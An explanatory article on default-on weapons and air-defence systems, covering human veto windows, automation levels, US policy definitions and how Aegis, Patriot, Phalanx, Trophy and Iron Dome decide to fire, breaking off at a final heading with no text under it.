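# Weapons and fire support systems that act unless an operator stops them

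## What it means for a weapon to act unless stopped

Most weapons do nothing until a person fires them. A smaller group can carry out every step from spotting a target to firing at it, while a person watches and steps in only to stop them. Nearly all of these are defences against missiles, rockets, shells and aircraft, which can arrive before a person has time to consider each shot. Some procedures for directing artillery work in a similar way, with a request for fire going forward unless a headquarters along the way objects. In both cases silence counts as permission, and how meaningful that permission is depends largely on how fast the response has to be and how much of it anyone can still undo once it has begun.

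Suppose a warship's radar detects an anti-ship missile forty seconds from impact. The ship's combat system classes the object as hostile, chooses an interceptor and works out when to launch it. In approval mode, the system shows this plan on a screen and waits for the operator to approve it. The operator is busy with another contact and does nothing, and the missile hits the ship. In default-on mode, the system would launch the interceptor on time in the same situation, because the operator did not stop it.

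Now suppose the object is a friendly aircraft that the system has misidentified. If the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in approval mode, even if no one has noticed the error, but shoots at the aircraft in default-on mode. Neither mode is inherently safe, because the choice between them determines which kind of mistake results when the operator does nothing.

In approval mode, a system recommends a response and does nothing until an operator approves it. In default-on mode, it carries out the response unless an operator stops it. An override is any operator action that prevents, suspends or ends a response the system would otherwise carry out.

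### The automation scale and the loop

Engineers described this difference long before the current debate about autonomous weapons. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale while working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward the human has no veto, and the levels differ only in how much the human learns afterwards, down to nothing at level 10.

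Approval mode is level 5. Default-on mode is level 6 if the restricted time is long enough for a person to stop the system. If it is too short, a system designed for level 6 behaves like one at level 7, where the operator learns of the action only afterward.

A single number for a whole weapon can mislead. *What to Automate* (2013) separates the level of automation, which is how control is divided between human and machine, from its type, which is the part of the work the machine supports. Parasuraman and his co-authors distinguished four parts: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A missile defence system may automate almost all the gathering and analysis in both modes, so that the modes differ only in the last two parts. The person who approves a shot is therefore often relying on information that a computer has gathered and analysed. *An Introduction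 to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires at a target beyond visual range, relying on radar data, altitude, airspeed and the reply, if any, to an electronic identification signal.

Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms describe approval mode and default-on mode in terms of the operator's role, calling them management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation needs a person's agreement before each significant action, so the operator makes a steady stream of small decisions. Under management by exception, the automation proceeds and the person intervenes only when something looks wrong. The operator then spends long periods watching and occasionally has to make a decision without warning, possibly quickly.

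The literature on weapons usually describes the human role in terms of a loop. In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz say that a human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets that a person has decided on. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person monitors it and can halt it. When nobody can monitor or halt it, the human is "out of the loop".

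The loop terms match the two modes only roughly. A pilot who launches a homing missile at a chosen aircraft is in the loop, even if nobody can recall the missile afterwards, because the term concerns who picked the target. "On the loop" can also overstate the operator's control. Scharre and Horowitz concede that engagements may be too short for the operators of defensive systems to prevent a wrong one, though they can shut the system down before it goes further. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, drew a harsher conclusion in a 2013 report that Scharre and Horowitz excerpt. He considered the human to be in effect out of the loop where the machine's processing runs too fast or the supervisor has no practical access to the information behind it.

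The US Navy applies a version of this idea to people, called command by negation. A subordinate commander, such as the officer responsible for a task force's air defence, tells the superior about a planned action and goes ahead unless the superior forbids it. This keeps a fleet from waiting on one overloaded officer. The term fits automated weapons less well, because a subordinate with doubts can hold fire, ask a question or report the doubts along with the plan, while a combat system has only the checks its designers built into it.

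### From detection to effect

The system handles an incoming missile in much the same stages in either mode. A sensor, usually a radar, detects an object. The system opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed, heading and assigned identity, and updates it as new radar returns come in. To identify the object, the system compares its behaviour with stored criteria and may send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft can answer. It then ranks the tracks by danger, so that a missile about to hit the ship ranks above one that will pass behind it.

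The engagement itself starts when the system assigns a weapon to a track. The system aims or readies the weapon, chooses when to fire, and fires. A guided interceptor then corrects its course in flight, and the engagement ends when the weapon detonates, hits or misses. Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the military names for the whole process, "detect-to-engage sequence" and "kill chain", in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. He also writes that machines took over these stages piecemeal, over decades.

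The two modes differ only in the step before firing. In approval mode, the system stops and waits for a person to approve. In default-on mode, it fires without waiting, unless its designers added a pause in which someone can object. The earlier steps are the same in both modes, and so are the errors they produce. If the system has misidentified an airliner as an attacker, the mistake is already in the track when the operator first looks at it. Approval mode gives the operator a chance to catch the mistake, but no new information to help do so.

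### Switching on, letting go ahead, stopping

Arguments over whether "a human decides" often run together three separate decisions: switching the mode on, letting one engagement proceed, and stopping it.

A person has to activate default-on mode. For example, a commander who judges that an attack is likely and that few friendly aircraft are nearby activates it for an hour or a whole watch. Work sees the order of events as a clear dividing line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A human chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a human activates it. A system that a human authorised can therefore fire at a target that no human chose. The system is still default-on for each engagement, even though a person activated the mode beforehand.

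The official US definitions leave little room for arguing that the commander approved all the engagements in advance, as a batch. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, still counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft; a general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft does not qualify. "Anything fast that is heading for this ship" is a class, so a commander who activates a defence against it has set a rule rather than selected a target.

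The boundary is less clear once targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the original selection still covers individual tanks that the drones find while searching the area, or whether the drones are now selecting targets themselves.

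In approval mode, an operator lets an engagement proceed by taking a visible action, with a time and a person attached to it, while in default-on mode the operator may do nothing. An investigator therefore cannot later distinguish an operator who studied the track and agreed with the system from one who was looking at another screen, unless the system also records what the operator examined.

Stopping an engagement is a separate power in both modes. An operator may approve a shot and realize a second later that it was wrong. Whether anyone can still stop the shot depends on the weapon and the timing, not on the earlier approval.

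The mode is a setting, so a weapon's technical abilities do not show how its crew runs it. The large air defence systems that Work describes can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. Human-factors researchers call this adaptable automation, and the standard example in *What to Automate* is an aircraft autopilot whose level the pilot can change at any time. Anduril has marketed its Altius armed drones as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage. On his account, a drone capable of default-on operation was running in approval mode. This evidence comes from the manufacturer, and a change of policy could reverse the arrangement without any change to the hardware.

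### The US definition of a supervised weapon

Under the US policy directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no further action from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

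Under the directive's wording, supervised weapons are thus a subset of autonomous ones, because they are fully autonomous weapons with a means of stopping them. Summaries can obscure this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "autonomous" with out of the loop, "human-supervised" with on the loop and "semi-autonomous" with in the loop, as if they were separate categories.

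The clause about damage is loose. The directive's glossary does not define "unacceptable", and the definition sets no time limit for stopping the weapon. It also does not require that an operator be able to stop every engagement before it has an effect. A gun that fires one burst in error before its operator shuts it down could still meet the definition, if the Department of Defense regards the damage from one burst as tolerable. The nearest guidance is the entry for "unintended engagement", which covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

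The same glossary, however, defines "failure" broadly to include human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, software faults, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. Operators are therefore supposed to be able to intervene even when a system is working as its engineers intended but has been fooled, which is harder to notice than a breakdown.

These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

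### How old and how common these systems are

Automated air defence began in something close to approval mode. According to Work, the US effort grew out of the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then the fear of atomic attack by bombers. From the late 1950s, a continental network called SAGE combined data from many radars, generated tracks and showed operators which defences were within range of each target. The operators then ordered the intercept. Modes that could complete an engagement under supervision came into service around 1980. Scharre and Horowitz date the US Navy's Phalanx gun to 1980, and both the Navy's Aegis combat system and Drozd, an early Russian system for protecting armoured vehicles, to 1983.

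A February 2015 count listed at least 30 countries with such systems, including Bahrain, Chile, China, Russia and the United States. The figure is still a usable minimum, but it is more than a decade old and somewhat imprecise. In one passage it covers countries that use such systems, and in another it covers those that "employ or have in development" at least one. It also counts countries whose equipment has a supervised mode, and doesn't measure how often crews switch that mode on.

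The systems on the list defended bases and vehicles with people in them, and they fired at objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft. The one doubtful case was a South Korean sentry gun aimed at people, because sources disagreed about whether it could fire without a person's authorisation. The operators were also next to the equipment, so they could disable the hardware by hand if the software failed or an attacker got into it.

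US planners are now considering the same arrangement well outside this setting. The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine a plan. But "monitoring" implies less control than "veto", and it is unclear from the passages Bloomberg quoted whether the person watching would have time to stop anything.

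## How much time an operator has to intervene

An operator can stop a default-on system only during the veto window, which opens when the operator can first judge the planned response and closes when it is too late to stop it. For a missile attack on a ship, anyone who knows the speeds and distances can estimate the window's length.

Start with the time between detecting the missile and the latest useful intercept, meaning the last point at which hitting the missile still protects the ship. Subtract the time the system needs to form and classify a track. Then subtract the interceptor's flight time, because the interceptor has to leave the ship before it can hit anything. In symbols:

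W = (D − R)/v − t − R/u

Here W is the veto window, D the distance at which the radar detects the missile, R the distance of the latest useful intercept, v the missile's speed, t the time to form and classify the track, and u the interceptor's average speed. The window ends at launch because the formula is for an interceptor that nobody can recall or destroy in flight.

### A worked example

Against a missile flying just above the waves, the curve of the Earth limits D. RF Essentials, a radio-engineering reference site, gives a formula for this radar horizon that allows for the slight downward bending of radar beams in ordinary air. With both heights in metres and the distance in kilometres, it simplifies to:

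d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

The following inputs are plausible assumptions and don't describe a particular ship. The radar is 20 m above the sea and the missile flies at 5 m, so the missile comes over the horizon about 27.6 km away. The system takes 10 seconds to form and classify the track. The interceptor averages 900 m/s and has to meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. Some margin is necessary because debris from a very close intercept can still damage the ship (Ousborne, *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*).

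| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to the 5 km mark | 75.5 s | 25.2 s |
| Less time to form and classify the track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less interceptor flight time | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Veto window | about 60 s | about 10 s |
| Share for each of six simultaneous missiles | about 10 s | about 1.6 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's time to intervene to a sixth, because the missile arrives sooner but classification and interceptor flight take just as long.

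The result for the fast missile is also sensitive to detection range. The horizon formula gives the distance at which the radar has a clear line to the missile, but the radar may not detect it until later. Reflections from waves or a nearby coast can hide a small target, and humid air just above the sea can strengthen or weaken the returning signal. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped the US Navy develop its Ship Self-Defense System, uses a shorter effective horizon of about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). With 18.5 km in place of 27.6 km, the window against the slow missile falls to about 30 seconds. There is no window against the fast one, because the last useful moment to launch passes just before the system finishes classifying the track.

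### Waiting uses up shots

The figures of 60 and 10 seconds are maximums, because they assume that the system holds fire until the last useful moment. If the system launches as soon as it has classified the track, the operator gets none of that time.

Designers have good reason to launch early, since an interceptor that misses at long range leaves time for another. On the assumptions above, an immediate launch would meet the 300 m/s missile about 18.5 km out. If the ship could launch again straight after each miss, it would get five attempts before the missile reached the 5 km mark. If it waited the full minute for an operator, it would get only one. Against the 900 m/s missile, the first attempt would come at about 9.3 km and the second at 4.7 km, just inside the 5 km mark, so waiting would reduce the interception distance more than the number of attempts.

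A faster interceptor helps mainly by letting the defence make its first attempt farther from the defended site. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman work through a case in which the radar detects a missile 56 km away and the defence takes 10 seconds to react. If both the missile and the interceptor fly at Mach 1, the speed of sound, they meet about 26 km from the site. A Mach 3 interceptor would meet the same missile at 39 km, while a Mach 1 interceptor would meet a Mach 3 missile at about 11 km. None of these cases includes time for an operator to intervene beyond the 10-second reaction time.

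### Several missiles at once

Attackers who send more missiles can use up the time an operator has to intervene. Boord and Hoffman distinguish a stream raid, in which missiles follow one another along the same path, from a simultaneous raid, in which they arrive together from different directions. They consider the simultaneous raid the worst case for timing. Missile makers have designed for simultaneous raids for decades. Ousborne noted in 1993 that French and Swedish firms were already promoting missiles that could adjust their thrust or route to arrive at nearly the same moment.

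The last row of the table simplifies by dividing the window by the number of missiles. An operator who sees six fast objects leave one hostile aircraft may judge them as a group. But a jammer on an attacking missile can create false tracks behind the real one, giving the operator more tracks to examine than there are missiles. The launcher also needs time. If it can fire only once every five seconds, as in one of Boord and Hoffman's examples, the ship in the worked example could launch at only two of six fast missiles before the window closed, even if the operator spent no time judging them.

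Designers are reluctant to lose engagements while an operator decides, because each lost engagement lowers the chance of stopping every missile. Prengaman and colleagues use that chance to measure a ship's defence against a raid. If one engagement defeats a missile with probability p, the ship gets M engagements against each missile, and N missiles attack, the chance is (1 − (1 − p)^M)^N, assuming that engagements succeed or fail independently. If p is 0.8 and six missiles attack, the ship escapes unhit about 26% of the time with one engagement per missile, 78% with two, and 95% with three. An operator's delay that loses the ship one round of engagements therefore adds a large risk, unless the delay also prevents a serious mistake.

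Many real attacks are slower. Task & Purpose reports that Yemen's Houthi forces fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over one ten-hour period during the USS Carney's deployment to the region, an average of one every 43 minutes. A rule that works at that rate may fail if all fourteen weapons arrive together.

### From milliseconds to minutes

Other weapons leave operators very different amounts of time. Systems that protect vehicles against rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles leave the least. *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (Feickert, 2016) describes these systems as acquiring, tracking and responding to a threat automatically. The National Interest's *New Army Tech Instantly Destroys Enemy Fire* (2016) cites US Army officials as saying this takes "a matter of milliseconds". That is a promotional phrase rather than a test result, but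 arithmetic supports the order of magnitude, since a grenade that averages 200 m/s and comes from 100 m away arrives in half a second.

The operator of a close-in gun has only seconds to intervene. In a 2024 CBS broadcast, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, a reporter describes a US destroyer using its gun to shoot down a cruise missile a mile away. At an assumed 300 m/s, the missile was a little over five seconds from the ship, and the gun's shells took part of that time to reach it.

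An operator defending against rockets and mortars usually has tens of seconds to intervene, because the projectile has to climb and fall. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar bomb fired at 200 m/s and an angle of 60 degrees stays in the air for about 35 seconds. If the radar takes 5 seconds to find it and predict its path, and the defence has to fire 10 seconds before impact, the operator has about 20 seconds. A rocket fired from nearby on a flatter path would leave less time.

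An artillery mission generally takes minutes. People at several posts pass on the request, check it and work out how to aim the guns, and any of them may have time to object. Delay is less dangerous than on a ship under attack because the target is usually not about to hit the person deciding. It matters more in counterfire, because a truck-mounted launcher can fire and drive away before return fire lands.

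### How long a person needs

Vetoing a system's action takes longer than pressing a button in response to an expected signal, which a person can do in about a quarter of a second. The operator has to notice the alert, find the right track, compare its speed, course and identity with everything else known about the area, decide that the system is wrong, and then act.

The available figures for this longer task are estimates from engineers and commanders. Prengaman and colleagues say manual decisions take "typically 15 s". The missile they consider covers the 10 nautical miles from the horizon to the ship in 20 seconds, which would leave 5 seconds for everything else, so they conclude that the defence has to be automatic. They do not explain how they arrived at 15 seconds, and they were arguing for a system their laboratory had helped design.

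In the transcript published by Rev, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper says a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, who captained the USS Mason, says his crew can detect such missiles one to two minutes out, so most of the warning time is not available for the captain's decision. Cooper's figure is misleadingly similar to the one from Prengaman and his fellow engineers, who were describing the time a person needs rather than the time a captain has.

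The Red Sea crews shot down more than a dozen of these missiles, so a trained crew can make some decisions in that time. But they were on alert for this threat, and in the cases the officers describe, firing was the right decision. Vetoing is harder because the operator must recognise that a track the system has classified as hostile is not. Neither source measures how long that takes, and an operator who is tired or has come to trust the system would probably need longer.

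Preparation can reduce the time an operator needs to intervene. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, argues that operators need three things to control a targeting decision: an understanding of how the system works and where it fails, an understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the system's decision. An operator can learn the system's weaknesses in training and build up a picture of the surrounding traffic during the watch, so only the scrutiny has to happen in the time available to intervene. An operator who has followed an airliner for ten minutes may need three seconds to see that the system has misclassified it, while one who has just looked up from another screen may not see it in twenty.

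### Three regimes

These comparisons suggest three regimes, with boundaries that are only as good as the estimates behind them.

An operator with less than about a second to intervene cannot veto an engagement. This applies to vehicle protection systems and to defense against the 900 m/s missile when the radar detects it at 18.5 km. In these cases, the human decision that matters is the earlier one to switch the system on.

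With roughly one to fifteen seconds, an operator can veto the system's action but usually has no time to understand what it is about to hit. The operator has to rely on an impression formed beforehand or on a general rule, such as stopping everything while friendly aircraft are overhead. Close-in guns fall in this range, as do the single fast missile in the worked example and the six slow ones, at 10 seconds each.

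An operator needs more than about fifteen seconds per track to make an informed decision about whether to veto. A single slow missile allows that much time, as do some mortar attacks and most artillery missions. Enough time does not guarantee an informed decision, because the track may already contain an error.

### Moving a system from one regime to another

A weapon can move from one regime to another if the window changes, and the most direct way to lengthen the window is to detect the missile earlier. Boord and Hoffman note that making a radar four times as high doubles the distance to its own horizon. In the worked example, raising the radar from 20 m to 80 m would extend detection to about 46 km and lengthen the window against the fast missile from 10 seconds to 30, enough for an informed veto. Few ships could carry a heavy radar that high, so in practice it has to be on an aircraft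 or a hilltop. More transmitter power is a poor substitute because it does not extend the horizon, and even in clear conditions a radar needs sixteen times the power to double its range against the same target.

Faster tracking also gives an operator more time to intervene. A rotating radar may take several seconds to scan the same object again. Ousborne expected upgrades to two naval radars to cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one.

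Ships can also share what their sensors detect. If another ship is 20 km closer to the attacker on the same line of approach, its radar can pick up a 900 m/s missile 22 seconds sooner. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes how US ships combine measurements from several vessels into one composite track. It illustrates this with a fictional attack on a group of amphibious ships. The officers watch an aircraft leave the commercial traffic, see the system reclassify it as hostile as it launches missiles, approve the early engagements and switch to full automatic for the last ones. One ship outside the data network survives because its own system fires automatically at a missile that has got past the others. The scenario comes from a planning document and is not evidence of how well the equipment works, but it shows how control can shift from operator approval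 to automatic fire within a single attack.

In a layered defence, long-range interceptors engage first, when a person may have time to judge each track, and short-range missiles and guns engage whatever gets through. If the outer layer is allowed to fire in time, operators have to leave fewer decisions to the gun, although they get no more time to intervene when it engages. In Whitely's scenario, the ships lose much of their early warning because strict rules of engagement make them wait for clearer signs of hostility.

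Attackers reduce the time available by using missiles that fly lower and faster and reflect less radar energy. A defender who gains ten seconds can use them to fire another interceptor instead of giving them to the operator. Ousborne wanted operators to manage the defence through rules entered in advance rather than react to each threat as it came.

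## How defensive systems decide to fire

When an operator has only seconds to stop an engagement, people have to make most of the decision before the missile appears, by writing rules that describe a threat. The system compares every track with these rules. When a track matches, the system either fires or prompts the operator for permission, depending on the mode. Militaries keep the exact values in the rules secret, but published accounts describe the same general form.

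### A generic rule

A radar picks up echoes and measures the distance and direction of each. If a second echo comes back from nearly the same place a moment later, the software estimates whether both came from one object. If they probably did, it joins them into a track and works out the object's speed and heading from the change in position. Some errors start at this stage. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper, points out that a turbulent atmosphere or a cluttered coastline can make a radar register objects that do not exist or miss ones that do.

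In the sequence Bode and Watts describe, the system then calculates the object's path and speed and checks them against the zones where it may engage, which are set to account for the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also send the coded radio query mentioned earlier, known as identification friend or foe (IFF).

The rule below is an invented example along these lines, with numbers chosen for illustration.

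```
For each track, at every radar update:

  hostile = speed is above 200 m/s
        AND altitude is below 300 m
        AND predicted path passes within 1 km of the ship
        AND there is no valid friendly or civilian reply
        AND position is outside the civilian air corridor

  IF NOT hostile:
      keep tracking

  ELSE:
      assign a weapon and calculate a launch time

      IF mode is APPROVAL:
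          show the plan
          fire only if the operator approves in time

      IF mode is DEFAULT-ON:
          fire at the launch time
          unless the operator has overridden
```

Here is how the rule treats the slower missile from the earlier worked example and an airliner passing overhead.

| Test | Missile | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed above 200 m/s | Yes (300 m/s) | Yes (230 m/s) |
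| Altitude below 300 m | Yes (5 m) | No (10,000 m) |
| Path within 1 km of the ship | Yes (100 m) | No (12 km) |
| No valid friendly or civilian reply | Yes | No |
| Outside the civilian air corridor | Yes | No |
| Result | Hostile | Keep tracking |

In default-on mode, the ship can launch at the missile as soon as it classifies the track. In approval mode, the operator has about a minute after classification to approve the launch.

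The system classes an object as hostile only if it passes all five tests, and the airliner fails four. If its transponder broke, it would still fail the tests for altitude and path.

The system may, however, misclassify a friendly fighter returning to its carrier. Suppose the fighter flies at 250 m/s and 150 m above the sea, on a path that will take it within 500 m of the ship. It is outside the corridor and its transponder has failed. It meets all five criteria, so the system classes it as hostile. Nothing on the ship has malfunctioned, and an operator who looks only at those five values will agree with the result. To stop the shot, the operator has to know something that is not in the rule, such as that a fighter is due back.

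Lowering the altitude limit to 100 m would spare this fighter but also let through any missile flying at 120 m. The rule already misses a missile that dives from high altitude and a drone that flies at 50 m/s. Covering those threats requires more rules, and each will also match some harmless traffic.

If several tracks match, the system also needs a rule to decide which to engage first. Designers might put a missile heading for an aircraft carrier ahead of one heading for its escort. Bode and Watts note that parameters programmed in advance determine this order, so a person has usually set it before the attack.

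The system repeats the tests at every radar update. If an aircraft turns away before launch, its track no longer passes them, and the system cancels the planned shot without any action by the operator.

### Aegis

The Aegis combat system on US cruisers and destroyers lets the crew write rules of this kind, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. They are if-then statements that an operator enters at a console. According to Montgomery, they can test:

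- a track's position, including its range, bearing and altitude;
- its movement, including its speed, its course and how close it will come to the ship;
- its assigned identity and its reply to the IFF query;
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

Before a deployment, the crew gets the characteristics of the weapons it is likely to face in the region. It then writes some general statements and some for particular threats. The threat-specific statements also list the sectors that the radar should search more intensively. The crew should revise the statements when the ship moves to another region, because a rule that fits the missiles and air traffic along one coast may not fit another.

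The crew can also choose how much of an engagement Aegis handles by itself. In the manual setting, operators manage the engagement and order the shot. In the intermediate setting, Aegis identifies the threat and prepares a response but needs an operator's permission to launch. In the automatic setting, it can go from detection to launch while the crew monitors it. The first two settings require an operator's approval to fire, and the last is default-on.

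A separate control, the Fire Inhibit Switch, uses a physical key to enable or disable the missile launchers. While the key is off, the ship cannot launch missiles, even if the doctrine statements allow it. The switch therefore protects against badly written rules as well as misread tracks. But it disables all the launchers together, so an officer cannot use it to block one doubtful shot and allow the others.

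On US Navy ships, Aegis normally needs a person's permission before launch. Montgomery, a Navy commander who interviewed Aegis operators, gives two reasons. The first is that the Navy expects a ship's commanding officer to decide on lethal force. The second is that operators distrust the system, because they do not fully understand how their doctrine statements interact and they know that the radar makes mistakes. Montgomery bases the second reason on a single interview with a former air defence instructor, so it is unclear how widely crews share this view.

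Montgomery thinks the Navy relies too much on this human check. The paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require permission before firing, the crew launches interceptors too late, and supersonic missiles hit the ship. The story shows how approval mode could fail, but not how likely that failure is, because Montgomery chose the timings. The interview evidence also suggests caution about automatic mode, because if operators cannot predict how their rules will combine, they cannot be confident about what the ship will shoot at, especially near commercial air routes.

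### Patriot

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence missile system, gives its operators a simpler choice between two modes. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

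In both modes, the software classifies tracks by features such as speed, altitude and, for aircraft, the transponder signal. It then displays tracks that match an enemy profile as hostile.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system that the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, so they could accept a high risk of error. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to identify. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" in that setting, meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, such as the friendly fighter in the example above.

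When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its practice after upgrading the system to engage ballistic missiles, which Patriot first did in combat during the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley agrees that these engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step, but he objects that the Army came to trust automatic mode in general because it seemed to have worked against one kind of target.

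He also criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being mostly all-or-nothing. An Aegis crew can write a narrow rule for one type of missile in one sector, whereas a Patriot crew in automatic mode has few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it. By Hawley's account, however, some Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 were in an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles.

During that war, after a Patriot unit shot down a British aircraft, commanders ordered units to keep their launchers on standby as a second safeguard. The system could still detect, classify and plan in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This resembles the Aegis key, and it means that a person approves readying the launcher rather than each shot.

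If the system has already classed a track as a threat, it fires when operators make a launcher ready. An order to ready the launcher is then an order to shoot, even though it sounds like preparation. A misunderstanding of this kind contributed to the loss of a US Navy jet.

The Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to engage without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. A unit can therefore have a default-on mode on its console that its orders forbid it to use. He also noted that asking for permission often takes longer than the time available to engage a ballistic missile.

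Patriot and Aegis follow nearly the same technical sequence but have opposite defaults. Montgomery links this difference between the Army and the Navy to what their systems defend against. The Army gave Patriot a narrow mission in a limited area and let relatively junior soldiers supervise it. An Aegis ship can fire in every direction at many kinds of target, and a mistaken launch could start a diplomatic crisis or worse, so the Navy reserves the decision to fire for the captain.

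### Phalanx, Trophy and Iron Dome

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range. Bode and Watts report that by 2017 manufacturers had built more than 850 of them for over twenty countries. A single mount carries the gun, a radar that searches for targets and another that tracks them. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets without waiting for an operator. The crew can stop the gun from firing with a hold-fire control, which leaves the radars working.

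The land version of Phalanx defends bases against rockets and mortar bombs. Its shells destroy themselves in the air so that any that miss do not land on people nearby. According to British military doctrine, which Bode and Watts quote, Phalanx can destroy rockets automatically "in self-defence" but only within "very limited parameters".

British practice may be stricter than this suggests. In November 2014, the government told the House of Lords that Phalanx could acquire its own targets but that a human had to authorise the release of weapons. Read literally, that describes approval mode, but it is unclear from the answer whether a person authorises every burst or authorises the gun to fire automatically for a period. The second would be much easier to carry out with only a few seconds before impact.

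Trophy is an Israeli system that protects tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its radars detect an incoming rocket or missile, and its computer works out whether the weapon will hit the vehicle. If so, Trophy fires a burst of small projectiles at the weapon. This can all take about half a second, so the crew's only choice is whether to switch the system on.

A tank commander deciding whether to turn on Trophy has to consider who is nearby, because Trophy's projectiles, or debris from the weapon it destroys, could injure soldiers walking beside the tank. A commander may therefore want the system on while driving through an ambush and off while infantry climb down from the vehicles.

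Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets fired at towns and bases, has more time. It predicts where each rocket will land and can ignore those heading for open ground, so operators have fewer engagements to judge. Accounts of the operator's role are imprecise. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012, in a passage quoted by Bode and Watts, that people supervising systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome can at most accept or override the computer's plan within seconds. Operators accept plans in approval mode and override them in default-on mode, so this description doesn't establish which mode crews normally use for Iron Dome. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that both systems give a human a chance to override, which could be true in either mode.

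### Who makes the earlier decisions

The people who write the rules and the people who choose the mode are often different, and they work with different information.

On an Aegis ship, the crew writes the doctrine statements, which are the rules for firing, shortly before using them, and the captain decides whether the ship may fire automatically. Because they serve together, a captain who doubts a rule may be able to ask the person who wrote it. Patriot's engineers built the engagement logic long before a given battle, and commanders in the field choose the mode. Trophy's crew has even less influence. Its designers decided which objects count as threats, and the vehicle commander decides whether the system is on.

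In these cases, operators have the least control over the rules of the weapons that give them the least time to act. A manufacturer can test a fixed rule more thoroughly than a ship's crew can test one it wrote recently. But the manufacturer cannot know where friendly helicopters will be flying on a given day, so the commander has to allow for them when choosing the mode.

The volume of air traffic matters a great deal to this choice. Montgomery cites figures from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, showing that in the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot units engaged ballistic missiles nine times while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a rule had wrongly classed one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. In default-on mode, the system would have fired at all four unless an operator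 stopped it.

The same rule would be much safer in empty airspace. A commander therefore needs to know how often the rule makes mistakes, how many friendly aircraft it will be applied to, and how likely an attack is. Operators who think of a system as 99.99% accurate may still be badly wrong about whether the next track it classifies as hostile is actually hostile.

### Counter-drone guns

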